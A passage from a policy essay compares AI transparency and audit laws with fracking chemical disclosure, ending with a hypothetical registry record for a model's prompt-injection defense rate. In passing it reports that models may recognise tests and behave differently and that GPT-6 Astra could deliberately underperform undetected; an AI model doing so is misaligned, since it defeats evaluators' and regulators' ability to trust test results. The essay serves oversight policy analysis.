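AI documents will be easier for outsiders to collect than fracking forms but much harder to check. Gary Allison could compare two registries at his desk, but checking a model's failure rate requires rerunning the test, which takes money, skill and sometimes a version of the model that the public can't use.

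### Harm that developers don't measure themselves

The best evidence that fracking disclosure changed anything came from river readings that companies didn't control. Those readings let Bonetti and colleagues compare places with and without fracking.

Comparing states won't work well for measuring the effect of an AI transparency law. A developer usually releases the same model in every state, so if New York's law makes a model safer, people in Ohio will benefit too. Comparing the two states could then show no difference even if the law had worked. Researchers would have to compare developers or models that the law covers with ones it doesn't, and the two groups differ in many other ways.

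They would also need records of harm from someone other than the developers. Victims such as Hugging Face are a promising source. California lets the public report critical safety incidents, but the state's emergency office has to review only the reports from developers and "may" review the others. Requiring the office to review public reports too would give the state at least one source of information that developers don't control.

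### Where the comparison breaks down

The CAS number 67-56-1 identifies methanol on every form, and readers can use it to find decades of independent research on the chemical. A registry could also number every version of an AI model. But readers could use that number to find only tests of that version, many of them run by its developer, and the version's behavior could still change with its instructions, tools and filters. The number would mainly help readers connect a system card with later incident reports.

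FracFocus has more than 200,000 forms. There are far fewer AI system cards, though they can be long (OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra runs to about 28,000 words). When one fracking form implies a hundred times more of a chemical than any other, researchers can spot the mistake. They can't do that with a few system cards that use different tests, because there is no normal range for comparison. But a small office could read every system card, which it couldn't do with the fracking forms.

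A list of what went into a model is a poor guide to how it will behave. Anthropic researchers showed in October 2026 that training data can pass a safety screen and still produce a misaligned model, one that behaves in harmful ways its developer didn't intend. Test results are more informative, but a model, unlike a fracking chemical, may recognize that it is being tested and behave differently. When pushed, GPT-6 Astra could even do badly on purpose without being detected.

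Disclosing some details about AI models could also help attackers. Publishing the exact prompts that got past a model's safeguards could let others repeat the attack, whereas naming the solvent in a corrosion inhibitor doesn't make a well easier to sabotage. Lawmakers therefore have a better reason to allow some secrecy in AI laws than they had in most fracking laws. That reason applies much more clearly to the prompts than to the share of attacks that succeeded.

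The biggest difference may be who responds to a disclosure. A fracked well has neighbors, and often a local newspaper or environmental group that can put pressure on the company. The people an AI model harms may live thousands of miles apart, and some won't know a model was involved.

Some groups could partly take the place of neighbors in pressing AI developers. Authors and publishers are already organized, business customers can refuse to buy a poorly documented model, and the national press follows the largest developers closely. Smaller developers may face little pressure, so publishing their documents could change less than disclosure did in fracking.

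### Publish, report in confidence or audit

John Bailey of AEI, a Washington think tank, calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. Published commitments also give the public something to hold developers to. The fracking record supports this position in another way, since outsiders may notice things that regulators never thought to look for, such as the jump in benzene on Texas forms.

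Longer disclosures won't necessarily help. Researchers at the University of California, Berkeley told NTIA that long model cards and system cards "are not serving the needs of users or affected people and communities". A developer can also publish a lot and still omit the most important evidence.

In its comments to NTIA, Credo AI, which sells software for managing AI risks, suggested disclosures for companies that build on a model and for the appropriate regulator, but not for the general public. Developers may be more candid if rivals and attackers can't read what they write. A regulator can also see the full evidence, including parts that would be redacted for the public. Fracking companies in Pennsylvania copied one another, so the concern about rivals is reasonable.

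Governments already use this approach for some information. California and New York require large developers to send confidential summaries of catastrophic risks from their internal use of models, normally every three months. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation has agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI to evaluate their models before release, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

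But confidential reporting depends on officials who have the time and skill to act. If they do nothing, the public may never find out. After the fire in Monroe County, Ohio, the secrecy rules may have kept some officials from telling others what the ingredients were. A confidential reporting system for AI would at least need to let agencies share reports with one another, as California's and New York's laws do.

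The third position is to rely on independent audits. Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits* compares AI auditors to accounting firms, which examine a company's private books and publish an opinion. With audits, a developer could keep its evidence secret and still have someone check it. Audits could also fill the largest gap in FracFocus, where EPA and outside groups found faults in the forms but didn't check them against what crews had pumped.

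*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Governor Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047, based its advice on "trust but verify". SB 53 relies more on trust than on verification. Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluators in July 2025 but later removed it, according to CSIS. Illinois went further in 2026 with a law that takes effect in January 2027 and requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2028, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

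Illinois may have trouble finding the auditors. In the column *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?*, Bramwell (2026) objects that the law describes "a profession that does not exist". California is trying to build one. *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (Xinhua, 2026) reports that the state must set up a registry of AI auditors by 2029, after which only registered people can carry out the audits it covers. OpenAI supported the laws, but the Business Software Alliance, a trade group, objected that California was creating its own standards while national and international ones were still developing.

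Independence is another problem, because the developer chooses and pays the auditor. Gounardes's bill would ban payments that depend on the result and would require auditors to have state accreditation from 2029. A company with a weak framework could also easily pass a thorough audit if the audit checks only whether the company followed that framework.

Publication has the best evidence, since streams became cleaner after states made companies disclose their fracking chemicals. But some of the pressure on those companies came from people living near the wells, and AI mostly has no equivalent group. System cards are also harder for outsiders to check than a list of wells, so audits matter more for AI than they did for fracking. Confidential reports suit details that could help an attacker, but they are a poor substitute for a public record of whether a model passed its tests. Ziosi and colleagues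 likewise want California to strengthen its system for evaluating models and ensure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

### One safety claim as a registry record

OpenAI's card for GPT-6 Astra reports that its defenses succeeded 99.79% of the time in the company's own prompt-injection tests. The table shows how that claim could be recorded in a hypothetical AI registry. The last column covers what California requires of large developers now and what New York will require from January 2027, assuming Astra is above their computing threshold.

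| Field | What the record would contain | Required by California and New York? |
|---|---|---|
| Record number | A permanent number for this claim | No |
| Developer | OpenAI, with contact details | Yes |
| Model | GPT-6 Astra, its release date and the exact version tested | Release date, but no version number |
| Intended use | What the model is for, and any general restrictions | Yes |
| Result | 99.79% success against prompt injection | Only as part of a catastrophic-risk assessment |
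| Size of the test | Number of attacks, and what counted as a failure | No |
| Setup | The model's instructions, tools and active safeguards | No |
| Tester | OpenAI, using an automated attacker that it had also used in training | Extent of outside involvement in catastrophic-risk assessments |
| Information withheld | For example, the text of successful attacks, with a reason and a review date | A reason for redactions, but no review date |
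| History | September 3, 2026, and every later change with the old value | No |
| Related incidents | Numbers of any reports involving the same weakness | No |

The number of attacks OpenAI tried matters because 0.21% is a small failure rate. In a test of 1,000 attacks, it would mean about two failures, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 0.02% to 0.7%. In a test of 100,000, it would mean 210 failures, and the range would narrow to about 0.18% to 0.24%. Even then, the figure would apply only to attacks like the ones OpenAI tried, and a new kind of attack might succeed much more often.

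Readers could learn of that limit from the "Tester" field, since Astra had already been trained against the same attacker. A business customer could use the "Setup" field to decide whether the result applied to its own product. If OpenAI had tested Astra with a filter that the customer planned to turn off, the customer should expect more failures.

Neither state clearly requires OpenAI to publish this result. Their laws cover assessments of catastrophic risk, and an ordinary prompt-injection attack might only expose someone's email. But OpenAI would have to summarize the assessment behind Astra's "Critical" cybersecurity rating, including the result, though it still wouldn't have to give the test's size or setup.

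A registry would need only a few dozen records for a 28,000-word card, covering the main safety results and linking each to the relevant passage. Readers could then compare models and still find the longer explanation. Comparisons would still be risky when developers used different tests, but readers could at least see from the records that the tests differed.

The record could still be wrong. SB 53 bans materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except those made in good faith that were reasonable at the time. This exception protects a developer that misreports a score by honest mistake and later corrects it. The "History" field would preserve both figures and the date of the correction, so an auditor could ask for the original test results and find out what went wrong.
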